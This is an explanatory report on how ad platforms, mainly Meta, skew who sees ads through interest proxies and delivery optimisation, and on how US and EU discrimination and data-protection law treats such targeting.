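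The three ads produced no significant differences when aimed at people who had donated to political campaigns, perhaps because Facebook knew too little about these donors to predict their reactions. The skew was also weaker in larger audiences. The researchers were a small, unknown advertiser, so the results may not apply to a presidential campaign with a long history on the platform.

### Lookalike audiences without demographic data

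If software can sort people by sex without being told their sex, removing demographic data from it may not help much. A tool that Facebook built after settling a lawsuit in 2019 provided a test of this. Special Ad Audiences, since withdrawn, was a version of lookalike audiences for housing, job and credit ads. When looking for people similar to those on an advertiser's list, it ignored age, gender, relationship status, religious and political views, school, postcode and the "interested in" field on profiles.

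Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, used the same lists of voters to create ordinary lookalike audiences and Special Ad audiences. When the list contained only women, 96.1% of viewers in the lookalike audience were female, compared with 91.2% in the Special Ad audience. When it contained only men, more than 95% of viewers in both audiences were male.

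For race and party, the researchers measured how many people on large lists of North Carolina voters appeared in each new audience. The table adds the representation ratio, with the group on the original list first.

| Original list | Tool | Same group included | Other group included | Representation ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% | 3.8 |
| Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% | 5.1 |
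| White voters | Lookalike | 42.0% | 16.9% | 2.5 |
| White voters | Special Ad | 35.8% | 10.4% | 3.4 |
| Democrats | Lookalike | 51.6% | 31.8% | 1.6 |
| Democrats | Special Ad | 42.2% | 25.8% | 1.6 |
| Republicans | Lookalike | 50.0% | 28.1% | 1.8 |
| Republicans | Special Ad | 47.0% | 25.0% | 1.9 |

By this measure, removing the demographic data left the political skew unchanged and increased the racial skew. The increase may be due to chance, because in a repeat with 20 lists for each race the skew was slightly smaller in the Special Ad audiences. The figures also cover only voters in one state, who were a small part of each audience.

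The researchers then acted as an employer looking for people like its current staff. They generated every possible Facebook company email address with two to five letters before the @ sign, and Facebook matched 11,000 of them to accounts. When they aimed a job ad at the Special Ad audience built from this list, 88% of viewers were male and 48% were men aged 25 to 34. For an audience built from random phone numbers, the figures were 54% and 15%. An employer could have used the tool in good faith, believing that it prevented discrimination.

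### Newer audits

These experiments are at least five years old, and Meta has changed its delivery system since. Under a legal settlement, it now corrects the delivery of some ads. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, an audit published in 2025, ran six ads with and without the correction. The uncorrected ads show how the system behaves on its own. The six ads were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services, and each had a $20 budget and an audience balanced by race and sex.

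The researchers measured skew as the share of views that would have to move from one group to another to give the expected mix. Racial skew was above 10% in all 18 trials. The hair product ad's audience was 60% to 65% Black, compared with the 42% the researchers estimated for a neutral result. Gender skew was below 5% in 15 of 18 trials, much less than in the 2019 job ads, even though the researchers had picked the hair and golf ads partly because they expected them to skew by sex. Meta's system may have become less sensitive to gender, or lumberjack ads may be an extreme case. We can't tell which from this audit, because none of the six ads was for a job.

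Gender skew has also appeared on Google Search. Corpus and Koenecke studied a state agency's search ads for a website that helps people start and run businesses. The agency wanted half of the audience to be women. It chose search terms and did not target either sex, but between April and November 2024 its ads consistently leaned towards users Google had labelled male.

### Does the skew just reflect what people want?

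Platforms say they show people relevant ads, and the results are often what most people would expect. In the 2019 tests, an ad for country albums reached an audience that was 80% white, while the audience for a hip-hop album ad was 13% white. Ali and colleagues accepted that the system could be working as intended if tastes differ this much between groups.

In some cases, relevance can't fully explain the skew. The women in Lambrecht and Tucker's study clicked more often than the men and still saw the ad less, so the price of reaching them must have outweighed their interest. In the political study, Ali and colleagues also ran ads that looked identical to users and led everyone to the same government page about registering to vote. The only difference was that the researchers showed Facebook's web crawler a copy of Trump's website for one ad and Sanders's for the other. The ads still skewed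 by party, and reaching the same number of people in a conservative audience cost 1.5 times as much for the ad paired with Sanders's site. Since the ads looked the same and led to the same page, they were equally relevant to the people who saw them.

However, the researchers had to trick the software to get this result. A real Sanders ad leads to his website, and conservatives probably are less likely to click on it. The transparent photographs have the same limitation. They show that Facebook predicts how people will react before anyone does, but those predictions can be correct.

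Imana and colleagues ruled out qualifications as the reason for the skew, but not preferences. Women may be more likely to click on an Instacart job than a Domino's one, perhaps because they know other women who work for Instacart. To test this, researchers would need to know how people who never saw the ad would have responded, but click rates cover only the viewers the software selected.

Even accurate predictions can skew who sees an ad. In the auction example, a correct prediction that men were a third more likely to click made them twice as likely to see the job. Many of the women who missed it would have clicked, and some would have been good candidates. Employers also want suitable applicants, and people who click aren't always suitable.

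The business ads are a harder case. Women own only 39% of American businesses, so men may well be more likely to click on an ad about running one. But the agency was advertising partly because women were under-represented, and showing the ads to the people most likely to click would have helped to keep them under-represented. On the other hand, Corpus and Koenecke cite work by Baumann and colleagues showing that if groups respond at different rates, forcing equal delivery makes the advertising less effective.

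### When interests become suggestions

Advertisers on Meta's platforms now find it harder to avoid delivery optimisation by choosing their own audience. With Advantage+, Meta's automated ad settings, the advertiser supplies a goal, a budget, a country and some pictures or videos, and the system determines who sees which version and at what price (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Advantage+*).

Choosing interests does not necessarily restore control, because Meta treats them as suggestions in many campaigns. According to Meta's *Advantage Targeting*, a developer guide updated in June 2026, the system can go beyond the chosen interests or lookalike audiences when this brings more results at a lower cost. Jon Loomer's *Detailed Targeting Is Mostly a Suggestion (And Other Updates)* reports that Meta already treated interests as suggestions in campaigns aimed at sales or app activity, and in 2024 extended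 this to campaigns aimed at clicks or website visits. Advertisers can press a button labelled "I need a specific audience", but Loomer's *I Need a Specific Audience* found no sign that the new label changes how the system works.

The expansion doesn't override the advertiser's choices of location, age or gender, so an advertiser selling headsets can still limit an ad to men. The interest "console gamers" is now a weaker proxy for men, but the audience may still skew male if the system finds that men respond more often and looks for others like them.

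The goal an advertiser picks matters more as a result. Jon Loomer's *A Guide to Meta Ads Targeting in 2026* gives the example of a service for businesses owned by women. If the goal is purchases, the advertiser probably doesn't need to limit the ad to women. If the goal is likes or comments, Meta may show the ad to men who are likely to like or comment but won't buy anything.

The ad's picture and text also matter more. DeFazio (2026), in *Meta Ads*, advises advertisers to vary their messages, presenters and offers so that Meta has more versions to match with different people. The ad's content then helps determine who sees it. An employer who illustrates a vacancy with a game controller may reach mostly men without selecting any targeting options, much as the bodybuilding ad did, and the ad's settings would still show it as open to everyone.

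In October 2026 Meta began testing a feature that gives advertisers more direct control over who sees each version of an ad. *Meta offers creative targeting for ads* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that companies using outside advertising software can set an age range and gender for individual parts of a campaign. A games company could show one video to young men and another to older women. The ad set, the group of ads that share an audience, must stay open to all genders and to everyone from 25 to 65, according to *Meta's per-creative audiences force ad sets to stay open to all genders* (Rijo, 2026). Anyone who checked only the ad set's audience would miss that each video was meant for one sex. Meta has not said how its delivery system will treat the new choices, so they may be limits or just more suggestions.

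### What your ads reveal about you

If platforms choose ads partly by predicting who people are, then someone who sees your ads can infer your traits from them. Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Ads Become Profiles*, using 435,314 Facebook ads that 891 Australian volunteers saw between 2021 and 2023. The volunteers answered questions about themselves and installed a browser extension that recorded their ads. The researchers gave Google's language model Gemini 2.0 Flash descriptions of each person's ads and asked it to guess the person's traits, without training it on the volunteers' answers.

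The model guessed a person's sex correctly from their whole ad history up to 76% of the time, against 50% for chance. Guessing "man" for everyone in Facebook's 2018 "console gamers" category and "woman" for everyone else would be right only 54% of the time in a group with equal numbers of men and women. A long run of ads gives much more information about sex than a single interest because it combines many weak clues.

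The model was less successful with politics. It chose the right party out of five options up to 42% of the time, compared with about 20% for guesses drawn at random from national figures. Some of the improvement probably came from choosing popular parties more often. On a measure that gives every party equal weight, it scored 26%, compared with 16% for the random guesses.

Guesses from a single browsing session were less accurate, and Gemini 2.0 Flash got sex right in 59% of sessions. On a sample of 100 sessions, the stronger model GPT-5 got 76% right and six human volunteers averaged 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On party, people got 25% right and the best model 32%. The models were also far cheaper and faster than people, so a company with a popular browser extension could profile its users from the ads they see without dealing with the platform.

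The study doesn't show how much of this information comes from delivery optimisation. Ordinary advertisers can still select men or women directly, so a man may see razor ads because the razor company targeted men. The source makes little difference to the person whose ads someone is reading.

Platforms could learn much more about people from their conversations with chatbots than from their clicks. In October 2025, Meta announced that it would start using people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose their ads, so that someone who chatted about hiking might see ads for boots. It promised not to use conversations about religion, politics, health and some other sensitive subjects, but harmless subjects can still act as proxies for protected traits. For example, a person who asks for help with *Call of Duty* is more likely to be a man.

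OpenAI also sells ads in ChatGPT, and in August 2026 the trade site that published DeFazio's article reported that these ads now had automated bidding. If that software bids more for people it predicts will respond, as Meta's does, it could skew an ad's audience, as the auction did for the employer's ad.

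## When is targeting by proxy unlawful discrimination?

Under US federal law, whether targeting by proxy is unlawful depends first on what the ad offers. A headset maker can aim its ads at men, openly or through a category such as "console gamers", but an employer who does the same with a job ad may be breaking the law. The outcome also depends on which trait the category stands in for and, for some claims, on why the advertiser chose it.

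### Which ads and traits the law covers

American discrimination law consists of separate statutes for separate parts of life, each with its own list of protected traits.

| Ad for | Main federal laws | Traits covered include | Can a practice be unlawful without intent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act; Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin; age from 40 | Yes, but the Justice Department now reads Title VII narrowly |
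| Housing | Fair Housing Act | Race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status, national origin | Yes, under a 2015 Supreme Court ruling |
| Credit | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, marital status, age | Disputed |
| Most other products | No general law on advertising | | Depends on state law |

State law matters most for products outside the first three rows. Many states ban discrimination in public accommodations (businesses open to the public). California's Unruh Civil Rights Act covers business establishments of every kind, and California courts apply it to online companies. Insurance ads, which the 2019 civil rights settlement with Facebook left out, can therefore lead to a lawsuit there.

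None of the federal lists in the table includes political party. Congress wrote them in response to particular kinds of exclusion, such as segregated housing and jobs closed to women, and has never extended them to the political views of private employees, tenants or borrowers. Federal law does stop government agencies from favouring most job applicants by party, so ICE's plan to recruit through conservative interests could raise a legal question that the same plan at a private security firm would not.

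Some local laws go further. The District of Columbia protects political affiliation in jobs, housing and public accommodations, and Seattle protects political ideology in the same areas. California and New York limit what employers can do about workers' political activity.

An interest that is a proxy for political party may also be a proxy for race, as liking the sitcom *Black-ish* probably is in the South. Employers are mostly free to discriminate by party, but one that excluded the show's fans from a job ad to avoid hiring Democrats could still face a claim over the effect on Black applicants.

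### Choosing a proxy on purpose

Disparate treatment means intentional discrimination, and an employer can't avoid liability for it by replacing a forbidden trait with a close substitute. In *McWright v. Alexander* (1992), a federal appeals court gave the example of an employer who rejects people with grey hair, which amounts to rejecting older people however the employer describes the policy.

The Supreme Court considered a looser substitute in *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993). A company had fired a 62-year-old man a few weeks before he qualified for a pension. The Court held that years of service and age are different things, so a decision based on years of service is not necessarily based on age. But it left open the possibility that an employer discriminates by age if he singles out people close to a pension because he assumes they are old.

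The "console gamers" category is a loose proxy for gender. It resembles pension status as a proxy for age more than it resembles grey hair. In 2018, about a third of the people in the category were women, and 85.5% of men were outside it. A court would therefore want evidence that the advertiser chose the category because it skewed male. Good evidence would include an email asking for more male applicants, or a record showing that the advertiser switched to gaming interests when Facebook removed the gender setting.

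A skewed audience counts as evidence of intent to discriminate, but is rarely enough to prove it. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that gave veterans priority for state jobs, even though more than 98% of the state's veterans were men. The Court held that proving intent required showing that the legislature acted because of the harm to women, not merely in spite of it. *Feeney* was a constitutional case about a state government, but courts use the same distinction when they look for intent in other discrimination cases.

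### When the effect is enough

A disparate impact claim doesn't require intent to discriminate. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a North Carolina power company that required a high school diploma or test scores for its better jobs. The requirements shut out far more Black workers than white workers, and the company hadn't shown that they were related to the work. Congress added disparate impact to Title VII in 1991.

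A worker bringing a claim must identify a specific practice and show that it causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally good alternative that does less harm.

These steps are harder to apply to an ad than to a test. Title VII protects employees and applicants, and a woman who never saw the ad is neither. Her lawyer would argue that the targeting stopped her from applying. Two federal appeals courts have ruled that the age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate impact claims, which matters for gaming categories because they lean young as well as male. The employer can also reply that it advertised the job elsewhere, so the Facebook audience doesn't represent everyone who had a chance to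 apply.

### The federal retreat since 2025

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to stop using disparate impact as far as possible. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, directed its offices to close every investigation that rested only on disparate impact by the end of September 2025, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). It sent the workers involved letters allowing them to sue on their own.

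In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the executive branch, concluded that the EEOC's reading of the law was unconstitutional because it pressured employers to discriminate by race. According to the Justice Department, the opinion would require an employer to show only that a practice is reasonable, useful or serves a valid business purpose. Many targeting choices would easily pass that test.

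The opinion doesn't bind courts. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advises employers that workers can still sue them under Title VII. By October 2026, the EEOC had also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its old hiring guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Speicher and colleagues took their threshold for judging ad audiences from the four-fifths rule, which comes from those guidelines.

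The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate impact rule and leave the matter to the courts. In August, HUD (2026) still described the repeal as a proposal. Even if HUD repeals the rule, tenants can rely on the Supreme Court's 2015 *Inclusive Communities* decision, as Kelly (2026) points out in *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations*.

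The law on credit has changed the most. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders, removed disparate impact from its rules effective 21 July 2026 (Orrick, *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions*, 2026). The bureau also narrowed a ban on discouraging people from applying for loans. That ban had stopped lenders from choosing not to market to Black communities (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). An advertiser does something similar by excluding people with a particular interest.

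The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group sued over the credit rule in October 2026, the second such lawsuit, Law360 reported. Fourteen state attorneys general had already said they would keep enforcing civil rights protections (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). A disparate impact case is also on its way to the Supreme Court, Law360's *Employment Authority* reports, so the theory could be narrowed or eliminated in more than one field.

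HUD argues that disparate impact liability leads companies to protect themselves by tracking race and adjusting their decisions to balance the numbers, which is itself discrimination. The argument has some force in advertising, because a platform can't correct a racially skewed audience without estimating its viewers' race. But disparate impact is the law's main tool against skews that nobody intended, such as the mostly male audience that delivery software may pick for a job ad.

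### From "ethnic affinity" to the 2022 settlement

The legal pressure on Facebook began with a test by the news organisation ProPublica. In October 2016 its journalists Julia Angwin and Terry Parris Jr. bought an ad aimed at people looking for a home, and excluded users with an "affinity" for African American, Asian American or Hispanic people. Facebook approved it within 15 minutes. Facebook said ethnic affinity was different from ethnicity because it reflected the pages and posts people liked. The company promised changes, but a year later ProPublica could still buy discriminatory housing ads.

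In March 2019, Facebook settled lawsuits brought by civil rights groups, a union and individual workers. It agreed to create a separate system for housing, job and credit ads, where advertisers could not target by age, gender or postcode and had far fewer interests to choose from.

HUD charged Facebook with housing discrimination nine days later. It alleged that Facebook let advertisers exclude parents and people born outside America, and also let them exclude users by proxy, through many interests closely aligned with protected traits, such as Hispanic culture or accessibility. HUD also objected to the delivery system, which it said could skew an ad's audience even if the advertiser wanted to reach everyone.

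Facebook chose to have the dispute heard in federal court, so the case went to the Justice Department. In June 2022 the company, by then called Meta, settled and paid a civil penalty of $115,054, equal to about half a minute of its 2021 revenue. The Justice Department said this was the most the Fair Housing Act allowed. Meta also accepted more burdensome terms. It stopped using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads, built a system to reduce skew in their delivery, and agreed not to offer housing advertisers any options that describe or relate to protected traits, which covers proxies as well as direct labels.

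The Justice Department told the judge that court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. Neither Meta nor the department appears to have announced an extension or said what would happen to the system afterwards. The department had called the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines unconstitutional 18 days before the end date, so an extension would have been inconsistent with its new position. Unless a court or the parties extended the agreement, Meta is no longer bound by it, though the Fair Housing Act still applies to the company.

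### Is the platform liable, or the advertiser?

An advertiser is easier to sue if it deliberately keeps women from seeing a job ad. In 2019 the EEOC found reasonable cause to believe that seven employers had broken the law by using Facebook's settings to keep job ads from women or older people.

Publishers have been held liable too. The *Pittsburgh Press* newspaper used to sort job ads into columns headed "Jobs—Male Interest" and "Jobs—Female Interest". In 1973 the Supreme Court upheld an order against this practice, issued under a city ordinance that banned helping employers to discriminate. The Fair Housing Act also forbids publishing a housing ad that indicates a preference for one group, so newspapers can be liable for ads that landlords place.

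Online platforms have a defence that newspapers lack, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The defence fails if the service helped to create or develop what was unlawful. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court denied immunity to a website that made people state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, then used the answers to decide which listings they saw. The court said a site would keep its immunity if it merely let users write their own filters, even if some of them used the filters to discriminate.

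*Liapes v. Facebook* applied this reasoning to ads. Samantha Liapes, a 48-year-old woman without life insurance, alleged that Facebook had kept insurance ads from her because of her age and sex. One ad had gone only to men aged 30 to 49. In 2023, the California Court of Appeal let the case go ahead. Facebook required users to give their age and gender, required advertisers to make a selection for both, and allegedly relied heavily on both when delivering ads. The court ruled that this made Facebook a co-developer of any discrimination, so it had no immunity under Section 230. It also held that Facebook could be liable for aiding the insurers, because it knew about their restrictions and carried them out.

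Liapes still had to prove her allegations, and the ruling has critics. The law professor Eric Goldman wrote in *Does California's Anti-Discrimination Law Ban Ad Targeting* that the ruling could make every ad network liable for targeting by age or gender. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Amicus Brief* called the theory boundless and argued that it ignored Facebook's role as an intermediary trying to provide neutral advertising tools that benefit millions of users. The critics have a point about ordinary products, because the court rejected profit as an excuse and its reasoning isn't obviously limited to insurance.

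The ruling is much less useful against proxies. California's act forbids only intentional discrimination, and Liapes succeeded at this stage because Facebook allegedly used age and gender themselves. The court noted that a business may favour customers who meet a condition that anyone could meet, such as wearing a shirt of a certain colour. Playing console games is also a condition that anyone could meet. If Meta's software stopped using gender and relied instead on gaming and hundreds of similar clues, a Californian would have to show that Meta had chosen those clues as substitutes for gender.

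The District of Columbia's law is broader. In *Equal Rights Center v. Meta*, a civil rights group alleges that Meta shows for-profit college ads disproportionately to Black users and public university ads disproportionately to white users. The complaint covers ad delivery based on race or proxies for race. Brookings describes the case as one of the few to focus solely on delivery algorithms.

In July 2025, a D.C. Superior Court judge refused Meta's request to dismiss the case. Her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* allowed a disparate impact claim to proceed under the District's Human Rights Act. The complaint linked a specific practice, steering ads by algorithm, to a specific disparity, which was enough at this stage. The judge also rejected Meta's Section 230 defence. Meta argued that the case blamed it for advertisers' content, but she found that the alleged harm came from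 Meta's own decision about who saw the ads. That harm would be the same even if the colleges' ads were lawful.

The cases suggest that a platform is most exposed to liability when its own software sorts the audience, and least exposed when an advertiser misuses an ordinary interest category. Suppose an employer picks "console gamers" to avoid showing a job ad to women. Facebook created the category, but it didn't ask the employer to choose by sex, and the category has innocent uses, so it looks more like the filter that the *Roommates* court was willing to protect. The employer would not have that defence.

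### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

European Union law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is treating someone worse because of a protected trait, and employers can justify it only in narrow circumstances. Indirect discrimination is an apparently neutral practice that puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Most interest targeting falls into the indirect category.

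Direct discrimination in EU law, unlike disparate treatment in US law, doesn't require proof of intent. Using a criterion that is inseparable from a protected trait can be enough. In *Dekker* (1990), the EU's Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused for that reason. An interest category such as "console gamers" is much less closely tied to sex, since it includes both men and women.

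In the EU, protection from discrimination depends on the trait. EU law bans race discrimination in jobs, housing and other services. Its rules on age, religion and sexual orientation apply only to work. The directive on sex equality in goods and services excludes the content of media and advertising. None of these rules covers political opinion, although Dutch and French law protect it at work.

In Europe, a claim of hiring discrimination doesn't always need an identified victim. In *Feryn* (2008), the director of a Belgian door company had said publicly that he would not hire immigrants because customers didn't want them in their homes. The Court of Justice found direct discrimination although no rejected applicant had come forward. This rule makes cases over targeted job ads much easier to bring, because people who aren't shown an ad usually don't know it existed.

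Two equality bodies have applied these rules to Facebook. The campaign group Global Witness advertised jobs in several European countries without targeting by gender, and Facebook showed the ads for mechanics mostly to men and those for pre-school teachers mostly to women. Global Witness and the Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which found in February 2025 that Meta had made an unlawful indirect distinction by sex. In October 2025, France's equality watchdog, the Defender of Rights, also found indirect sex discrimination and recommended that Meta change how it delivers job ads.

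Neither decision is legally binding, and Meta disagreed with the French one. But both bodies held Meta responsible for a skew that no advertiser had requested, without needing to show that Meta intended it. A US federal agency would now be very unlikely to bring an equivalent case.

### Do people need to belong to the group?

The law still has a gap if a platform can argue, as Facebook did in 2016, that liking things associated with a group is different from belonging to it. Sandra Wachter, a law professor at Oxford, calls targeting people by such interests affinity profiling. In *Affinity Profiling and Discrimination by Association in Online Behavioural Advertising* (2020), she proposed closing the gap with discrimination by association, which protects people who suffer because of their link to a protected group.

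The Court of Justice recognised discrimination by association in *Coleman* (2008), in which a mother alleged that her employer had treated her badly because her son was disabled. It went further in *CHEZ* (2015). A Bulgarian electricity company had put its meters six or seven metres up on poles in a mostly Roma district, where residents couldn't read them, but at eye level elsewhere. A shopkeeper in the district who wasn't Roma complained. The Court held that the race equality rules protected her too, because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours.

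Suppose a landlord excludes people interested in R'n'B in order to avoid Black tenants. Some of the people excluded will be white fans, and others will never have liked the music, because Facebook's labels are often wrong. In Wachter's view, all of them could complain. Black users could do so without telling a court or a platform their ethnicity, and the landlord couldn't defend himself by saying he had excluded people only for their affinity with the music.

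The EU Court of Justice has not applied the concept of discrimination by association to interest labels, and some of its other rulings point towards a narrower approach. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender asked customers born outside the EU and the Nordic countries for extra identification. The Court found no ethnic discrimination, because country of birth alone doesn't determine ethnic origin and the rule didn't disadvantage any particular ethnic group. A company could make the same argument about targeting based on an interest with a mixed audience.

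In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue that lawyers are too quick to treat algorithmic bias as indirect discrimination. They say some proxies are close enough to a trait to count as direct discrimination, which is much harder to justify. The Markup found that Facebook still offered "BET Hip Hop Awards" as an interest after removing "BET". The argument would help if an advertiser used that interest to exclude Black people, but it would do little about targeting based on an interest in gaming.

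Discrimination by association also lets more people complain, but it doesn't add new protected traits. It doesn't help someone whom a landlord excludes simply for playing games, with no thought of sex, race or age. Wachter's proposal is therefore most useful where the link to a protected group is already clear and the platform is relying on a technicality. In weaker cases, claimants would still need audience statistics, which platforms hold and users can't see.

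### Three ads aimed by gaming

If a games studio advertises a job to console gamers in order to avoid women, this is disparate treatment in the United States. More likely, the studio wants people who know games, and the question is whether the targeting has a disparate impact on women. In 2018, women were 41% as likely as men to be in Facebook's console gamer category, well below the four-fifths guideline. The studio would have to defend the category as a way of finding good candidates.

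A studio hiring a game designer could argue for using the category, but the argument is weak. The share of women Facebook labeled was only about half the share who say they play on a console every week, so the label probably misses many women who know the product. The studio could instead ask for experience with games in the ad itself and show the ad to everyone. If the studio is hiring an accountant, the category has almost nothing to do with the job.

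A woman could still bring this claim in court, but the EEOC would not pursue it for her, and it is unsettled whether the law protects someone who never applied. If courts adopted the Justice Department's looser test, the studio would probably win. In Europe, the studio would have to show that the targeting was necessary, and it would probably lose if it advertised the job nowhere else.

If a landlord excluded console gamers from the audience for a rental ad, men would have been 0.91 times as likely as women to remain in it, so a claim based on impact by sex would probably fail. If he wrote to his agent that he wanted to keep young men out, he would be discriminating by sex, and the small effect would be no defence. If he excluded gamers only because he thinks they are noisy, he would be excluding people by a trait that federal law doesn't protect.

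The result could differ by race, because an interest in online games was much more common among Black voters in North Carolina than among others. If 25% of Black users and 5% of everyone else had such an interest, an ad that excluded it could reach 75% of Black users and 95% of others. Black users would be 0.79 times as likely to see the ad, just below the four-fifths threshold, so excluding a gaming category that creates little disparity by sex could support a claim of race discrimination. Meta's rules now block this kind of exclusion, but the law would apply equally to a platform that allowed it.

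**A political campaign can lawfully target console gamers nearly everywhere in the United States.** Election ads fall outside the rules on housing, jobs and credit, and the First Amendment strongly protects political speech. Federal law would not stop the campaign even if it chose the category as a proxy for Republicans, though the category is a weak proxy.

The platform's legal position is slightly less certain. The District of Columbia protects political affiliation in public accommodations, and the judge in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta* accepted for now that ad delivery is a service to users. Someone could therefore argue that software that withholds campaign ads from Republicans denies them that service. No court appears to have accepted this argument, and Meta would have a strong First Amendment reply. In Europe, equality law would rarely affect the campaign, but rules on personal data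 and political advertising might.

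## When does an interest category count as sensitive personal data?

In the European Union, an interest category counts as sensitive when it reveals something such as a person's political opinions, religion or ethnic origin. The EU's highest court interprets "reveals" to include deductions, even wrong ones. It has not ruled on how likely a deduction has to be to be correct, which matters most for interests. An interest in a party leader almost certainly counts, one in console games almost certainly doesn't, and lawyers could argue either way about hunting.

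Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, forbids companies from processing data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. It also covers genetic data, some biometric data, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. The exception that matters most to advertisers is explicit consent.

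Gender is not a special category of personal data, so an advertiser who uses "console gamers" to reach men is not handling special category data about their sex, even if every gamer is a man. Ordinary privacy rules still apply, so the platform needs a legal basis for its gaming label, and users can object to its use in marketing. Under these rules, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in January 2025 that the French railway company SNCF did not need customers' titles, "Mr" or "Ms", to sell them train tickets. Equality law may also forbid the targeting if the ad is for a job.

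### Three rulings on deduction

The Court of Justice first dealt at length with sensitive traits deduced from other data in a Lithuanian case, *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022). An anti-corruption law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online with the names of their partners. A reader who sees that a man's partner is called Jonas can deduce the man's sexual orientation, so the Court held that publishing the name was processing of special category data, even though a name is not sensitive in itself.

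The CJEU based part of its reasoning on the wording of Article 9, which forbids processing data "revealing" political opinions or ethnic origin but uses "concerning" for health and sexual orientation. The Court accepted that "revealing" fits with indirect clues, while "concerning" seems to require a closer link. It still refused to give health and sexual orientation weaker protection, because the purpose of the law is to protect private life. The wording therefore best supports a broad reading, one that includes indirect clues, for politics and ethnicity, the traits that interest categories most often stand in for. The Lithuanian court had also asked about data that indirectly disclose political opinions, but the CJEU's answer mentioned only sexual orientation.

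A year later, the CJEU applied the rule to Facebook in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*. Germany's competition authority had objected to Meta collecting data on people's visits to other websites and linking it to their Facebook accounts. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, those websites included gay dating sites and the sites of political parties. The Court held that a visit could reveal sensitive information even if the user typed nothing in.

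The prohibition on processing sensitive data applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. A platform therefore can't defend an interest label by pointing out that about 30% of its labels are wrong, or that it only wanted to sell ads.

Article 9 has an exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public", and Meta might argue that this covers likes, which Facebook uses to build many of its labels. The Court held that clicking a Like or Share button on another site meets this test only if the user has explicitly chosen beforehand to show the information to an unlimited number of people.

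The third case, *Lindenapotheke* (2024), involved a German pharmacist who sold non-prescription medicines on Amazon. A competitor sued, arguing that the orders were health data and that the pharmacist needed the customers' explicit consent. Customers might have been buying for someone else, so an order didn't prove that the buyer was ill. The Court held that the orders were health data even if the medicines were for the customers only "with a certain degree of probability". It added that the prohibition would apply even if the information concerned someone other than the customer.

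On the same day, the Court decided *Schrems v Meta* (2024), which involved interests more directly. The Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems complained that Facebook had shown him ads aimed at gay people. Facebook had analysed his interests and those of his friends, rather than using his sexual orientation directly. He had also received an ad for an Austrian politician because he resembled people who had liked the politician. The Court ruled that Meta could not use all the data it held about a person for advertising without limiting how long it used the data or which types it used. It did not decide when an analysis of interests starts to reveal a sensitive trait.

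### How likely is likely enough?

On the broad reading of these rulings, data are sensitive if anyone could use them to deduce a listed trait with some probability. The Court has said that accuracy and purpose don't matter, and it has refused to exclude data that reveal a trait indirectly. An interest that makes it more likely that someone is conservative would then count as data revealing a political opinion.

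The narrow reading relies on the facts of the cases, where the inferences were strong. If a man has a husband, it is almost certain that he isn't heterosexual. In *Lindenapotheke*, the condition a medicine treats is printed on the packet, and the only doubt was about who would take it. None of the rulings involved data that raises the chance of a trait from, say, 20% to 25%. In the Facebook case, the Court also told the German court to check whether the data "actually allow" sensitive information to be revealed, which would be pointless if every slight correlation were enough.

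Maciej Szpunar, the Advocate General who advised the Court in *Lindenapotheke*, had proposed a narrower test. He thought the orders supported only hypothetical or imprecise conclusions about a customer's health, so they were not health data. The Court did not follow him, which makes it harder to argue that a deduction must be nearly certain, though a lower threshold could still apply.

The main objection to the broad reading is that it makes almost everything sensitive. Surnames are clues to ethnic origin, food orders to religion, and postcodes to both. Hardly any interest is equally common among supporters of every party, so nearly all of Facebook's labels are at least slight clues to a person's politics. The 2023 ruling makes the problem worse. It held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set, so one revealing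 label could bring a profile of hundreds under the prohibition.

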